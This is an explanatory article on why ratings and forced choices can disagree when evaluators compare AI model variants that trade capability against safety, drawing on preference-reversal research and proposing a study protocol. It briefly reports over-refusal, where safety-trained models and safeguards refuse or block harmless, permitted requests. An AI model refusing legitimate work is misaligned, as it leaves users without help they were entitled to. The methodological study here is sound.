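# When ratings and forced choices disagree about which AI model offers the better trade-off between capability and safety

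## Two ways to ask which model variant is better

People who build or use artificial intelligence often have to choose between variants of a single model, such as checkpoints from different points in its training or versions of the same base model with different safety training. An evaluator can compare variants by giving each one a rating, which is a score on a fixed scale, or by making a forced choice, which means picking one of two. These methods sometimes give opposite answers, even though they seem to measure the same thing and much of AI development treats them as interchangeable.

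In a fictional example, variant A solves 78% of the problems in a coding test and refuses 94% of harmful requests, while variant B solves 70% and refuses 98%. An evaluator who sees the variants one at a time rates A 8 out of 10 and B 7 out of 10. The same evaluator then sees them side by side, must choose one, and picks B. This is a reversal, which means that an evaluator rates one option strictly higher but chooses the other.

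Few experiments appear to have tested directly for reversals between whole variants described by capability and safety figures like these. Most of the evidence concerns single outputs of language models, or decisions outside AI about gambles, job candidates and consumer goods.

### Why a safer variant can be a weaker one

Choosing between A and B is hard because safety training often weakens a model's other abilities. Askell and colleagues first studied this effect in 2021 under the name "alignment tax", according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *Safety Tax* (2025) traced it through the two stages of building a reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Reasoning training made the model better at reasoning but less safe, and later safety training restored its safety but took away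 some of its reasoning ability. Huang and colleagues used two safety datasets in that work, and greater safety came with a larger loss of general capability, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025).

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, give the loss an exact definition. Let J(θ₀) be a model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks before safety training, and J(θ) its average score afterwards. The safety tax is then

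T = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ)).

If B were simply A after another round of safety training, and the coding test represented all reasoning tasks, the tax would be 78 − 70 = 8 percentage points.

The tax arises because training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and the step that most improves safety may point partly against the one that most improves reasoning. Sun and colleagues remove the opposing part of each safety step, and they report that this eliminates the tax in models of 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Their mathematical guarantee is first-order, so it holds only for small steps, and the test results are their own. The survey, by contrast, defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance. If the newer result holds up, the trade-off comes from particular training methods, and some pairs of variants will not involve one.

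A model that refuses most harmful requests can also refuse harmless ones. Sun and colleagues note that safety training tends to increase this over-refusal. B's 98% counts only harmful requests, so an evaluator who sees only that figure can't tell how often B refuses harmless ones.

Developers can also create variants without retraining. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, had the safeguards lifted in some areas. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said that they trigger, for any reason, in less than 5% of sessions on average. It did the same in September with Fable 5.1 and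 Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for that pair says Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of its stronger cyber capabilities, and accepted that it would continue to block some benign uses. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer blog paddo (2026) attributes to this tradeoff a 5.1-point gap in Anthropic's own benchmark table between two configurations with identical weights. The gap is on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. This is a secondary reading of a single benchmark, but the pair is about as close to A and B as a real release comes.

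### Who makes the comparison, and in what form

How people judge such pairs depends on their role. Annotators, whom developers pay to judge model outputs, may score answers singly or rank them against each other. Domain experts often grade against a marking scheme. A release committee may approve or reject one candidate, or pick between two. Users choose between models when they decide which one to use. Language models now do much of this judging too, and machine-learning researchers call the models' ratings "pointwise" and their choices "pairwise". Sun and colleagues, for example, use only pointwise ratings. They have a language model score each response for safe reasoning, absence of malicious content, consistency and usefulness, and they train on the combined score.

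Psychologists have used a third form of question, matching, in which the evaluator fills in the missing figure that would make two options equally good. For the fictional pair, the evaluator might see that B solves 70% of the coding problems and state what share of harmful requests B must refuse to be as good as A. B actually refuses 98%, so an answer of 97% implies that the evaluator considers B better, while 99% implies a preference for A.

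All three forms should produce the same winner if the evaluator has a settled preference. The assumption that equivalent ways of asking produce the same order is called procedure invariance. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic in 1988, compares it to weighing. A pan balance shows which of two objects is heavier, and any other sound way of weighing them should give the same order, because each object has a definite weight that the instrument merely detects. The classical theory of preference treats the worth of an option in the same way.

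Rankings of models depend on this assumption whenever their authors present them as showing which model is better, and not merely which one wins under a particular question. The usual tool for turning choices into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a positive strength, s, and sets the probability that evaluators choose option i over option j at

s_i / (s_i + s_j).

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose evaluators choose B over A in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B over a third variant, C, in 75 of 100. B is then 1.5 times as strong as A and 3 times as strong as C. That makes A twice as strong as C, so the model predicts that evaluators would choose A over C two-thirds of the time, though they never compared the two. Because the strengths come only from choices, average ratings of the same variants could still put A first,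 and a reader who saw only the strengths or only the ratings would not see the conflict.

The same risk extends to training data. Developers commonly use people's choices between outputs to train a reward model, which gives each output a single score, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Others collect ratings directly. If ratings and choices favour different outputs, the kind of feedback developers collect helps determine how the finished model behaves. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) documents disagreements between annotators' ratings and rankings of the same pairs of responses, though its evidence concerns single outputs rather than whole model variants.

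### Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambles

The classic failures of procedure invariance come from gambling experiments. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of hypothetical bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the first bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The second had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average of $3.94. The students picked the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each.

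Whenever they had chosen the bet they were more likely to win, 127 of the 173 students later put a higher price on the bet with the larger prize. Across all the answers, 42.5% showed this pattern and only 3.1% showed the opposite inconsistency. Lichtenstein and Slovic compared these figures with a model in which people have one true preference and sometimes misreport it. Random errors could not explain why one inconsistency was so much more common than the other. The students also did not seem indifferent, since they described their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them.

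In another experiment, 14 students received lengthy instructions and played for real winnings. Six reversed every time they could, and five did so sometimes. The researchers then interviewed 11 of them and pressed them to resolve the inconsistency, if necessary by demonstrating a "money pump". The experimenter sells the student the large-prize bet at the student's high price, swaps it for the bet that is more likely to win, which the student prefers, and buys that one back at the student's lower price. The student now has less money and no bet, and the cycle can start again. Six students changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

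Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, whereas a choice offers no such starting point. Economists suspected that the reversals were an artefact. Slovic recounts in *The Construction of Preference* that Grether and Plott ran an experiment in 1979 to discredit the finding, with special incentives and the option to declare indifference, and still found reversals. Later researchers did eliminate them, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic also describes a 1990 study he did with Tversky and Kahneman, which found that circular preferences explained 10% of the reversal patterns. The other 90% were failures of procedure invariance, meaning that the price and the choice did not express the same valuation.

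These experiments compared choices with prices, not with ratings, which matters for A and B. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier found that ratings of a gamble's attractiveness, like choices, depended mainly on the probabilities, while prices depended mainly on the amounts of money. Ratings and choices therefore tended to agree on gambles. The 1971 result shows that the form of a question can reverse an order of preference, but it gives no reason to expect scores out of 10 to differ from choices in the same direction as prices did, or at all.

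### Two differences that usually come together

One of the students in the last experiment said that his assessment of the large-prize bet had changed because he was no longer comparing it with anything. When the students switched from choosing to pricing, they also switched from seeing two bets to seeing one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, insist on treating these changes separately. People may see options one at a time (separate presentation) or side by side (joint presentation), and they may answer by giving a value on a scale or by making a choice. Presentation and the type of answer tend to change together, because anyone who picks one of two options sees both, while people generally score or price options one at a time.

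| | Separate presentation | Joint presentation |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer on a scale** | An annotator scores A out of 10 and, on another day, scores B. Outside AI: an employer names a salary for one programmer without seeing the other candidate. | An annotator sees A and B on one page and scores each. Outside AI: shoppers see several microwave ovens together and rate how likely they are to buy each. |
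| **Answer by choice** | A release committee votes yes or no on A, and months later on B. Outside AI: a buyer accepts or rejects houses as they come on the market. | An evaluator sees A and B together and picks one. Outside AI: shoppers see the same microwave ovens and pick one. |

The bottom-left cell holds accept-or-reject decisions. These are choices, but not forced ones, because a committee could approve both variants or neither.

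Preferences can reverse depending on whether people see the options together or separately, even when the form of the answer stays the same. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would pay two candidates for a programming job. One had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5; the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw both offered more to the experienced candidate, $33,200 against $31,200. Among students who saw only one, offers were higher for the candidate with the better grades, $32,700 against $26,800. The $2,000 difference among students who saw both was too small to be conclusive by itself, but the shift between the two conditions was far larger than chance would explain. Hsee attributes the shift to evaluability, which is how easily people can judge a figure good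 or bad without another to compare it with.

The form of the answer can also change which option people favour, even when the presentation stays the same. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson in which every participant saw the same products together. Participants who had to choose favoured cheaper, lower-quality goods, such as a $139 Goldstar microwave oven, while those who rated their intention to buy favoured more expensive, better ones, such as a $179 Panasonic. One possible explanation for such results is the prominence effect, the finding that the attribute people regard as more important carries more weight in choice than in matching or rating.

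Many comparisons change both at once, moving from the top-left cell of the table to the bottom-right. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White did this in a study of a dispute between neighbours, which Hsee and colleagues also review. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800; another gave each of them $500. When participants saw both settlements together and chose the more acceptable one, 75% picked the unequal one. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. The reversal is large, but the design does not separate the effect of seeing the settlements side by side from the effect of being asked to choose.

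The evaluator of A and B also changed two things at once, moving from separate to side-by-side presentation and from scoring to choosing. A third question, which shows both variants together and asks for a score for each, would help to separate the two causes. If B now scores higher, seeing the variants side by side was enough to change the order. If A still leads, being asked to choose also mattered. Separate presentation is a matter of degree, though. Hsee and colleagues point out that a person who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones and compare, so an annotator who rates B an hour after A is already partway to joint presentation.

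## Measuring how often ratings and choices disagree

Researchers measure how often ratings and choices disagree by collecting both for the same options and counting the conflicts. The count depends on the design of the two tasks and on noise, because evaluators sometimes give different answers when asked the same question twice.

### Setting up the two tasks

The researcher first decides whether the same people will do both tasks. If different people do them, a conflict may show only that people differ. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, first scoring each from 1 to 5 and later comparing them in pairs. The specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%, though they did not all see the same paintings. In *EuroExec*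 (2026), evaluators both scored and ranked language models' answers to executive decision tasks. Each person's own scores and rankings agreed more closely than the judgements of different people did. Using the same evaluators for both tasks removes these differences between people, but evaluators may remember their earlier answers. Someone who remembers giving A an 8 and B a 7 may choose A to look consistent, which would hide a reversal.

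The order of the tasks and the delay between them affect how much people's memory of the first task influences the second. Zhao and colleagues had every specialist finish the ratings, rest for two days and then compare pairs, so that the comparisons could not influence the scores and the specialists were less likely to recall them. But because everyone rated first, the researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of growing familiarity with the paintings, separate from the effect of choosing. Having half the evaluators choose first would balance the order, but those evaluators would remember the comparison when they rated the options one at a time, so they would not be judging each option entirely on its own. A researcher can check for this by comparing only the first task each person did. Longer delays weaken memory further, but they also give people time to change their minds.

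If the safer variant always appears on the left in a side-by-side comparison, a habit of picking the left-hand option will look like a preference for safety. Annotators in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compared answers from a baseline model and two versions with further training. They were not told which model wrote each answer, and the labels A and B were randomised separately for every question. Randomising stops the habit from favouring one variant, but the habit still adds noise, which researchers can measure by showing each pair in both orders.

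How a study handles ties affects which kind of disagreement it finds. An evaluator who considers two options equal but must pick one will pick more or less at random. If that person's ratings happened to differ slightly, about half of those picks will count as reversals. With a tie button, many of these cases become tie mismatches, where one procedure produces a tie and the other a winner. The button's wording can also matter. In *Peering Through Preferences*, it read "Equally Good/Bad (Use Sparingly)", which probably discouraged ties.

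A single tie button also merges two different opinions. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built from users' side-by-side comparisons of chat responses, with four possible answers: left preferred, right preferred, "both good" and "both bad". To calculate Bradley-Terry strengths, the method described counts either kind of tie as half a win for each model. That may be fine for a ranking, but a release committee needs to know which kind of tie it was, because "both good" means that it could release either variant and "both bad" means that it should release neither. Ratings keep this difference, since two scores of 6 out of 7 differ from two scores of 2. An evaluator who gives both variants a 6 and then answers "both bad" has contradicted themselves, but an analysis with a single category for ties would count the equal ratings and the tie as agreement.

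Coarse rating scales can produce ties even when the evaluator sees a difference. On a 7-point scale, for example, many pairs will tie if most scores fall between 5 and 7. A 100-point scale nearly eliminates ties, but it also records differences that the evaluator may not mean. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who scored the same neutral AI answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Researchers using such a scale should decide in advance how large a difference must be to count as a preference, and can use repeated ratings to set the threshold.

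Finally, researchers must decide whether evaluators judge single outputs or whole variants. Researchers usually collect judgements of outputs and average them, so the result depends on the prompts. Scale AI's users compared responses from the same Claude models with and without extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it answers. Thinking helped on difficult prompts but made little difference on easier ones, so a harder set of prompts would have favoured the thinking versions more. If a researcher used different prompts for the ratings and the choices, the ranking of two variants could flip even if no evaluator's preference changed.

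People who read only a small sample of outputs can also miss differences in rare failures. The fictional variant A from the first section refuses 94% of harmful requests and B refuses 98%. In a sample of 25 harmful requests, A would fail to refuse 1.5 on average and B 0.5, so a reader might not notice a difference that is obvious from the percentages.

### Consistency, reversals and tie mismatches

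To compare the two procedures, the researcher turns each pair of ratings into a verdict. If A scores higher, the verdict is A; if the scores are equal, it is a tie. The consistency rate is the share of comparisons in which this verdict matches the evaluator's choice. All other comparisons are either reversals or tie mismatches, so

consistency rate + reversal rate + tie-mismatch rate = 100%.

Two procedures will sometimes agree by luck. If ratings favour A half the time and choices favour A half the time, with no ties and no connection between them, they will still agree in half of all comparisons. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. To find the agreement expected by chance, the researcher multiplies the share of ratings that give each verdict by the share of choices that give it, and adds up the products. Then

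kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when the procedures always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts.

### The 500 comparisons of Bansal, Dang and Grover

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover applied this kind of count to 500 pairs of individual responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model that was modest even by 2023 standards. Human annotators either scored responses from 1 to 7 or compared two and picked one or called them equal. Four annotators handled each item, and the researchers pooled the answers of three. They also had GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, do both tasks for about 42,000 pairs. Each cell below gives the human percentage first and GPT-3.5's in brackets.

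| | Choice: equal | Choice: response 1 | Choice: response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings equal** | 13.3 (27.7) | 12.4 (14.7) | 15.1 (15.0) |
| **Response 1 rated higher** | 8.2 (9.7) | 13.1 (7.4) | 7.8 (4.5) |
| **Response 2 rated higher** | 9.3 (9.7) | 6.4 (4.4) | 14.2 (6.9) |

The human ratings and choices agree in the three cells on the diagonal, which add up to 13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2 = 40.6%. The reversals are 7.8 + 6.4 = 14.2%. The other four cells are tie mismatches and come to 45.0%. (The total is 99.8% because of rounding.) Ratings gave a tie, a win for response 1 and a win for response 2 in 40.8%, 29.1% and 30.0% of cases, while for choices the shares were 30.9%, 32.0% and 37.1%. Chance agreement is therefore

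0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 = 0.330,

and kappa is (0.406 − 0.330) / (1 − 0.330), or about 0.11. The same steps give the figures for GPT-3.5.

| | Humans | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency rate | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Reversals | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| Tie mismatches | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Chance agreement | 33.0% | 38.3% |
| Kappa | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Reversals where both procedures name a winner | 34% | 38% |

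The paper correctly reports a headline figure of about 60% disagreement between ratings and choices, but in about three-quarters of the human disagreements, one procedure produced a tie and the other a winner. When both produced a winner, the winners differed in about a third of cases, compared with the half expected by chance.

GPT-3.5 appears slightly more consistent than the humans until kappa corrects for its many ties. Its ties in the choice task also arose differently from the humans' ties. The prompt allowed only two answers, and the researchers asked about each pair in both orders. They recorded a tie whenever GPT-3.5 contradicted itself by changing its answer when the order was reversed, which happened for 47.1% of pairs. In smaller tests, the overall disagreement between ratings and choices was 54% for a later version of GPT-3.5 and 50% for GPT-4.

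Different people did the two tasks, so the human figures do not show that anyone contradicted themselves. The researchers recruited 26 annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, of whom 13 gave ratings and 13 made choices. (Zhao and colleagues describe the data as coming from the same annotators, but the paper's appendix contradicts this.) The 14.2% therefore combines any effect of the procedure with ordinary differences of opinion between the two groups.

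To measure roughly how much annotators differ from one another, the researchers compared the fourth annotator's choice with the majority choice of the other three, giving full credit for a match and half credit when only one side said "equal". The score was 62.7%. Scoring the human table the same way gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so one group's ratings predicted the other group's choices about as well as one person's choices predicted those of other people. The comparison is inexact because the table pools three annotators on each side. Pooled verdicts should be steadier and agree more often than one annotator agrees with a majority, so the procedure may have had some effect. Still, most of the disagreement could have arisen even if rating and choosing measured exactly the same preferences.

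Bansal and colleagues also found that the two responses tended to be closer in quality when human ratings and choices picked different winners. The scores differed by 1.28 points on average in those cases, compared with 1.58 points when ratings and choices agreed. In a smaller exercise, some annotators explained their answers, and their explanations suggest that raters and choosers may look for different things. One instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that followed a long list of rules. The raters gave one response a 2 because it broke most of the rules, and gave the other a 4. Two of the three choosers still preferred the response that had scored 2, and one of them called the alternative "kind of boring in comparison". This is a single example, which the researchers selected to illustrate the point.

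The researchers also collected ratings with the two options shown together. These ratings gave a different winner from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. That is about as much disagreement as when the form of the answer changed along with the presentation. Presentation could therefore explain most of the disagreement, but the researchers didn't repeat the separate ratings, so noise could also explain much of it.

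### When the evaluation favours its own kind of feedback

The disagreement also affected which system looked better overall. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices. They then had Alpaca-7B write 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest for each instruction. The two resulting systems differed only in how they selected responses. Human annotators compared both systems, and Alpaca-7B without selection, against an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

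When the annotators made choices, Alpaca-7B alone won 33.9% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Using a reward model trained on ratings to select its responses raised this to 39.2%, a gain of 5.3 points, while using one trained on choices raised it to 45.1%, a gain of 11.2 points. When the annotators gave ratings instead, the gains were 5.0 points with the model trained on ratings and 4.3 with the model trained on choices. The model trained on choices no longer had an advantage, but its deficit of 0.7 points is too small to count as a reversal, because a win rate based on 553 instructions has a standard error of roughly 2 points.

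The order of the systems did reverse in another test, which used a different type of reward model and GPT-3.5 as the judge. Under ratings, the system trained on ratings won 47.7% of the time and the one trained on choices won 42.0%. Under choices, the figures were 43.9% and 47.3%. The researchers also fine-tuned Alpaca-7B itself on the selected responses, again with GPT-3.5 as the judge. When the judge made choices, the version trained on choices gained 6.4 points and the version trained on ratings gained 5.1. When the judge gave ratings, the gains were 1.1 and 2.1 points. These differences are small, but in both tests each system did better than the other under the type of feedback it was trained on. This part of the study comes closer to comparing whole variants, although the evaluators still saw single outputs and neither system was designed to be the safer one.

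### How often evaluators contradict themselves

Repeat disagreement is the share of cases in which evaluators change their answer to the same question in the same format. It can be high even for people with a clear preference. Suppose an evaluator picks A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last. The evaluator will pick A and then B in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of repeats, and B and then A in another 16%. That makes 32% in total. In general, someone who picks A with probability p contradicts themselves with probability

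2p(1 − p).

A real study also found a repeat disagreement of 32%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two responses from the same language model, one of which drew on stored memories about them. Ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons three days later and preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first found one response much better, and 58.6% where they had found it only slightly better. Some participants may have changed their answer to "about the same" rather than to the other response, so not all of the 32% would count as reversals. The painting specialists were more consistent when Zhao and colleagues showed them 30 pairs a second time, with agreement ranging from 78.3% to 93.3%, though as few as ten other pairs could separate the two showings.

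These studies concern different people and materials, so their figures can't be subtracted from the 34% of decisive comparisons that reversed in Bansal, Dang and Grover's table. They do show that noise alone can produce disagreement of that size. A proper comparison needs the same evaluators to judge the same pairs more than once. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), language models judged which of two texts students would find easier to understand, and their inconsistent verdicts were concentrated among texts that human teachers had ranked close together. So if a researcher measured repeat disagreement on easy pairs and reversals on difficult ones, ordinary noise would look like an effect of the procedure. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the more widely used human-feedback datasets for training language models lack the repeated items needed for this check.

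With the right repeats, there is a simple way to compare the two kinds of disagreement. Let p be the probability that an evaluator rates A higher and q the probability that the same evaluator chooses A, and leave ties aside. If the answers are independent, the two procedures disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The average repeat disagreement of the two procedures is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second expression from the first leaves

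(p − q)².

If p and q are equal, the evaluator's ratings and choices disagree no more often, on average, than repeats of the same procedure. If the evaluator rates A higher 80% of the time but chooses A only 60% of the time, the procedures disagree in 44% of cases and the average repeat disagreement is 40%. The excess is only 4 percentage points, even though p and q differ by 20. An evaluator who rates A higher 90% of the time and chooses A 10% of the time shows an excess of 64 points. Disagreement rates are therefore good at detecting complete changes of preference but can easily miss moderate ones, so it helps to look at the direction of the reversals as well.

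### When reversals run mostly one way

Suppose 100 evaluators each rate A and B and then choose between them, with no ties. Sixty-eight favour B both times and 2 favour A both times. Of the 30 who reverse, 24 rate A higher but choose B, and 6 rate B higher but choose A. If the reversals came from noise that affected both procedures equally, each direction would be equally likely, and the split should be close to 15 and 15. McNemar's test measures how far the observed split is from an even one:

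(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 324/30 = 10.8.

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 10.8 or more about once in 1,000 times. The calculation leaves out the 70 evaluators who were consistent. The test assumes that each reversal is independent, so a researcher should not treat several reversals by one person as if they came from several people.

The measurement also needs labels that identify the more capable variant and the safer one. With those labels, the direction of the reversals shows whether forced choices favour safety more than ratings do. In Bansal, Dang and Grover's data, the labels "response 1" and "response 2" are arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect reversals to favour either.

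Unequal noise can produce the same split without any change of preference. Suppose all 100 evaluators really prefer B, but 26% of their ratings and 8% of their choices wrongly favour A. A mistaken rating is then followed by a correct choice in 24% of cases (0.26 × 0.92), and a correct rating by a mistaken choice in 6% (0.74 × 0.08). These match the earlier 24 and 6, so McNemar's test gives the same result. Rating could plausibly be the noisier task, because the evaluator has to keep a scale in mind from one option to the next. When Zhao and colleagues converted their specialists' scores into verdicts on pairs, kappa between specialists was 0.306, compared with 0.373 for their direct choices. However, that difference reflects disagreement between people and is weak evidence of how consistent each person was.

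*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) works through this problem for decisions about risk. It compares choices between a safer and a riskier option with valuations, which are a form of matching. Its model assumes that each person has one stable preference and that errors in either direction are equally likely, but allows choices and valuations to be noisy to different degrees. The noisier procedure produces answers closer to 50–50. A person who prefers the safer option will still favour it more than half the time under both procedures, but perhaps 60% of the time under the noisier one and 95% under the other.

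That rule applies to each individual but not necessarily to a group. Suppose 60% of evaluators prefer A, rating it higher 95% of the time but choosing it only 55% of the time. The other 40% prefer B, rating it higher 55% of the time and choosing it 95% of the time. Overall, the group rates A higher 75% of the time but chooses it only 35% of the time. The majority reverses even though each individual favours the same variant more often than not under both procedures. This extreme case requires the two groups to make different errors. If everyone's errors follow the same pattern, the possible gaps are smaller.

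O'Donoghue and colleagues then apply their model to 323 earlier experiments on risk. In most of them, people favoured the safer option more often when choosing than when giving valuations, which researchers had taken as evidence of unstable preferences. Under the strongest assumptions about noise, only 20% of the experiments were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. But group totals may have been too weak a test of stability. In a second dataset, each person had both made choices and given valuations, so the researchers could use the links between the two. Assuming that preferences and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. About half of the departures showed more caution in choices, and half showed more caution in valuations.

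Economists have long disagreed about how far noise can explain reversals. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) describes a 2009 model by Blavatskyy that attributes reversals to noise in how people compare gambles with prices. *The Physics of Preference* (2023) notes that people often choose differently when they see the same gamble again, but that reversals remain a problem for many theories that allow for such randomness. All of this evidence concerns gambles, so it can't settle how evaluators behave with A and B, but it is a reason to collect data on individuals.

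### Using repeated questions to separate noise from changed preferences

Repeating both tasks can show which explanation is right. In the earlier example, 100 evaluators all prefer B but make errors in 26% of ratings and 8% of choices. If they did both tasks again, 38% would contradict their earlier rating and 15% their earlier choice, showing that ratings are noisier. About 6 of the 100 would rate A higher and choose B both times. If the 24 who showed this pattern the first time had instead held different preferences under the two procedures and made no errors, all 24 would repeat it.

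Real data will usually contain some of each, and psychologists separate them with true-and-error models. Such a model assumes that every evaluator has a true preference when rating and a true preference when choosing, which may differ. It also assumes that each procedure has its own error rate, e, which is below 50%. An evaluator who answers each question twice contradicts themselves when exactly one of the answers is an error. Repeat disagreement, d, is therefore 2e(1 − e), and solving for the error rate gives

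e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

A repeat disagreement of 32% implies an error rate of 20%.

Two ratings verdicts and two choices can form 16 patterns of answers. The researcher estimates the error rates and the share of evaluators with each combination of true preferences by finding the values that best fit how often each pattern occurs. The researcher then fits the model again with the share of true reversals fixed at zero. If this version fits the data much worse, noise alone cannot explain the disagreements.

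The method assumes that errors are independent, which fails if evaluators remember their first answers and repeat them. This makes noise look smaller than it is, and so makes reversals look more genuine. The method also assumes that true preferences stay the same between rounds. In its simplest form, it uses a single error rate, although some evaluators are more careful than others and close pairs produce more errors than easy ones. With enough data, a researcher can estimate separate error rates for different pairs.

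### What totals alone can show

Sometimes a researcher has only totals, perhaps because one group gave the ratings and another made the choices. The totals still set a lower limit on disagreement. Leave ties aside, and let x be the share of evaluators who would rate A higher and choose B, and y the share who would rate B higher and choose A. Evaluators who favour A under both procedures count equally towards both totals. Subtracting A's share of the choices from A's share of the ratings therefore leaves x − y. The total disagreement is x + y, which can't be smaller than the difference between x and y. So

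disagreement ≥ |A's share of ratings − A's share of choices|.

Among the 100 evaluators above, A won 26 of the ratings and 8 of the choices. These totals imply that at least 18 people reversed, and the true number was 30. When different groups do the two tasks, this minimum is an estimate, because the groups may differ by chance. A difference in noise between the tasks can also create a gap between the totals, so a high minimum proves that ratings and choices disagree, but not that anyone's preference changed.

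A low limit doesn't show that the procedures agree, because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. In Bansal, Dang and Grover's table, response 2 received 50.4% of the verdicts from human ratings and 52.6% of the choices, with ties counted as half. Someone who saw only those totals, about 2 points apart, might conclude that the procedures agreed.

McNemar's test compares x with y, and by the same algebra the difference between them equals the gap between the two shares. Finding that most reversals go from A in the ratings to B in the choices is therefore the same result as finding that ratings favour A more often than choices do.

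### A protocol for comparing whole variants

The protocol proposed below would test whether people rate one model variant higher but choose another when the variants trade capability against safety. It uses short descriptions of whole variants and includes ratings made while the variants are shown together.

1. Prepare ten pairs in which one variant is more capable and the other is safer, using figures from real models where possible. Make some pairs close and others less so. Give every variant a card with the same three figures: the share of coding problems it solves, the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless requests it refuses by mistake. Add two check pairs in which one variant is better on all three.

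2. Describe one purpose, such as releasing a coding assistant to the public, and use it throughout. Ask "How suitable is this variant?" for ratings and "Which variant is more suitable?" for choices. If the ratings asked about quality and the choices asked about release, a conflict might reflect nothing more than the difference between those questions.

3. Give each evaluator three tasks. In one, the evaluator sees the cards singly, in shuffled order, and scores each from 0 to 100. In another, the evaluator sees the cards in pairs and scores both. In the third, the evaluator sees the pairs and must pick one variant from each, then says whether the two were really equal and whether each would be acceptable for release. Ask about acceptability in the rating tasks too. The researcher can then analyse the choices with or without ties and can tell "both good" from "both bad".

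4. Run each task in its own session, with at least two days between sessions. There are six possible orders for three tasks, so assign a sixth of the evaluators to each. Afterwards, repeat all three sessions with the cards reshuffled. Randomise which variant appears on the left the first time and swap the sides the second time.

5. Recruit enough people to detect a lopsided split. If 70% of reversals run one way, a researcher needs about 47 independent reversals for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. At the 14.2% reversal rate in Bansal, Dang and Grover's table, that means about 330 comparisons. Answers from the same person are not independent, so the study needs more than this. Ninety-six evaluators, 16 for each order, would provide 960 comparisons of the ten main pairs in each round.

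6. Run a small pilot and use its repeated ratings to decide how many points apart two scores must be to count as a preference. Also decide in advance how many wrong answers on the check pairs will exclude an evaluator. Publish both rules before the main study begins.

7. Report the full three-by-three table for each pair of tasks, along with the consistency rate, kappa, reversals and tie mismatches. Report repeat disagreement for each task on the same pairs, and compare its average with the disagreement between tasks. Then use only each evaluator's first session to check whether the pattern holds among people who had not yet done another task.

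8. Count how many reversals favour the safer variant and how many favour the more capable one. Use a version of the asymmetry test that allows for several answers from each person, and fit a true-and-error model to the repeated answers. Compare the joint ratings with the other two tasks to separate the effect of presentation from the effect of having to choose.

9. Repeat the study with a second group who read outputs from the variants in place of the cards. Fix the mix of coding tasks, harmful requests and harmless requests that sound harmful, and use the same prompts for every task. To test a language model as the evaluator, start a new conversation for each question instead of waiting two days, and present every pair in both orders.

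Disagreement between ratings and choices is evidence that the procedure changes people's preferences only if it exceeds the disagreement found when people repeat the same task, and if the same people reverse in the same direction in both rounds more often than expected from the estimated error rates. If disagreement between the tasks is high but no higher than disagreement on repeats, the evaluators' answers are noisy, and collecting more answers per pair would help more than changing the form of the question.

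## Why choosing gives more weight to the attribute seen as most important

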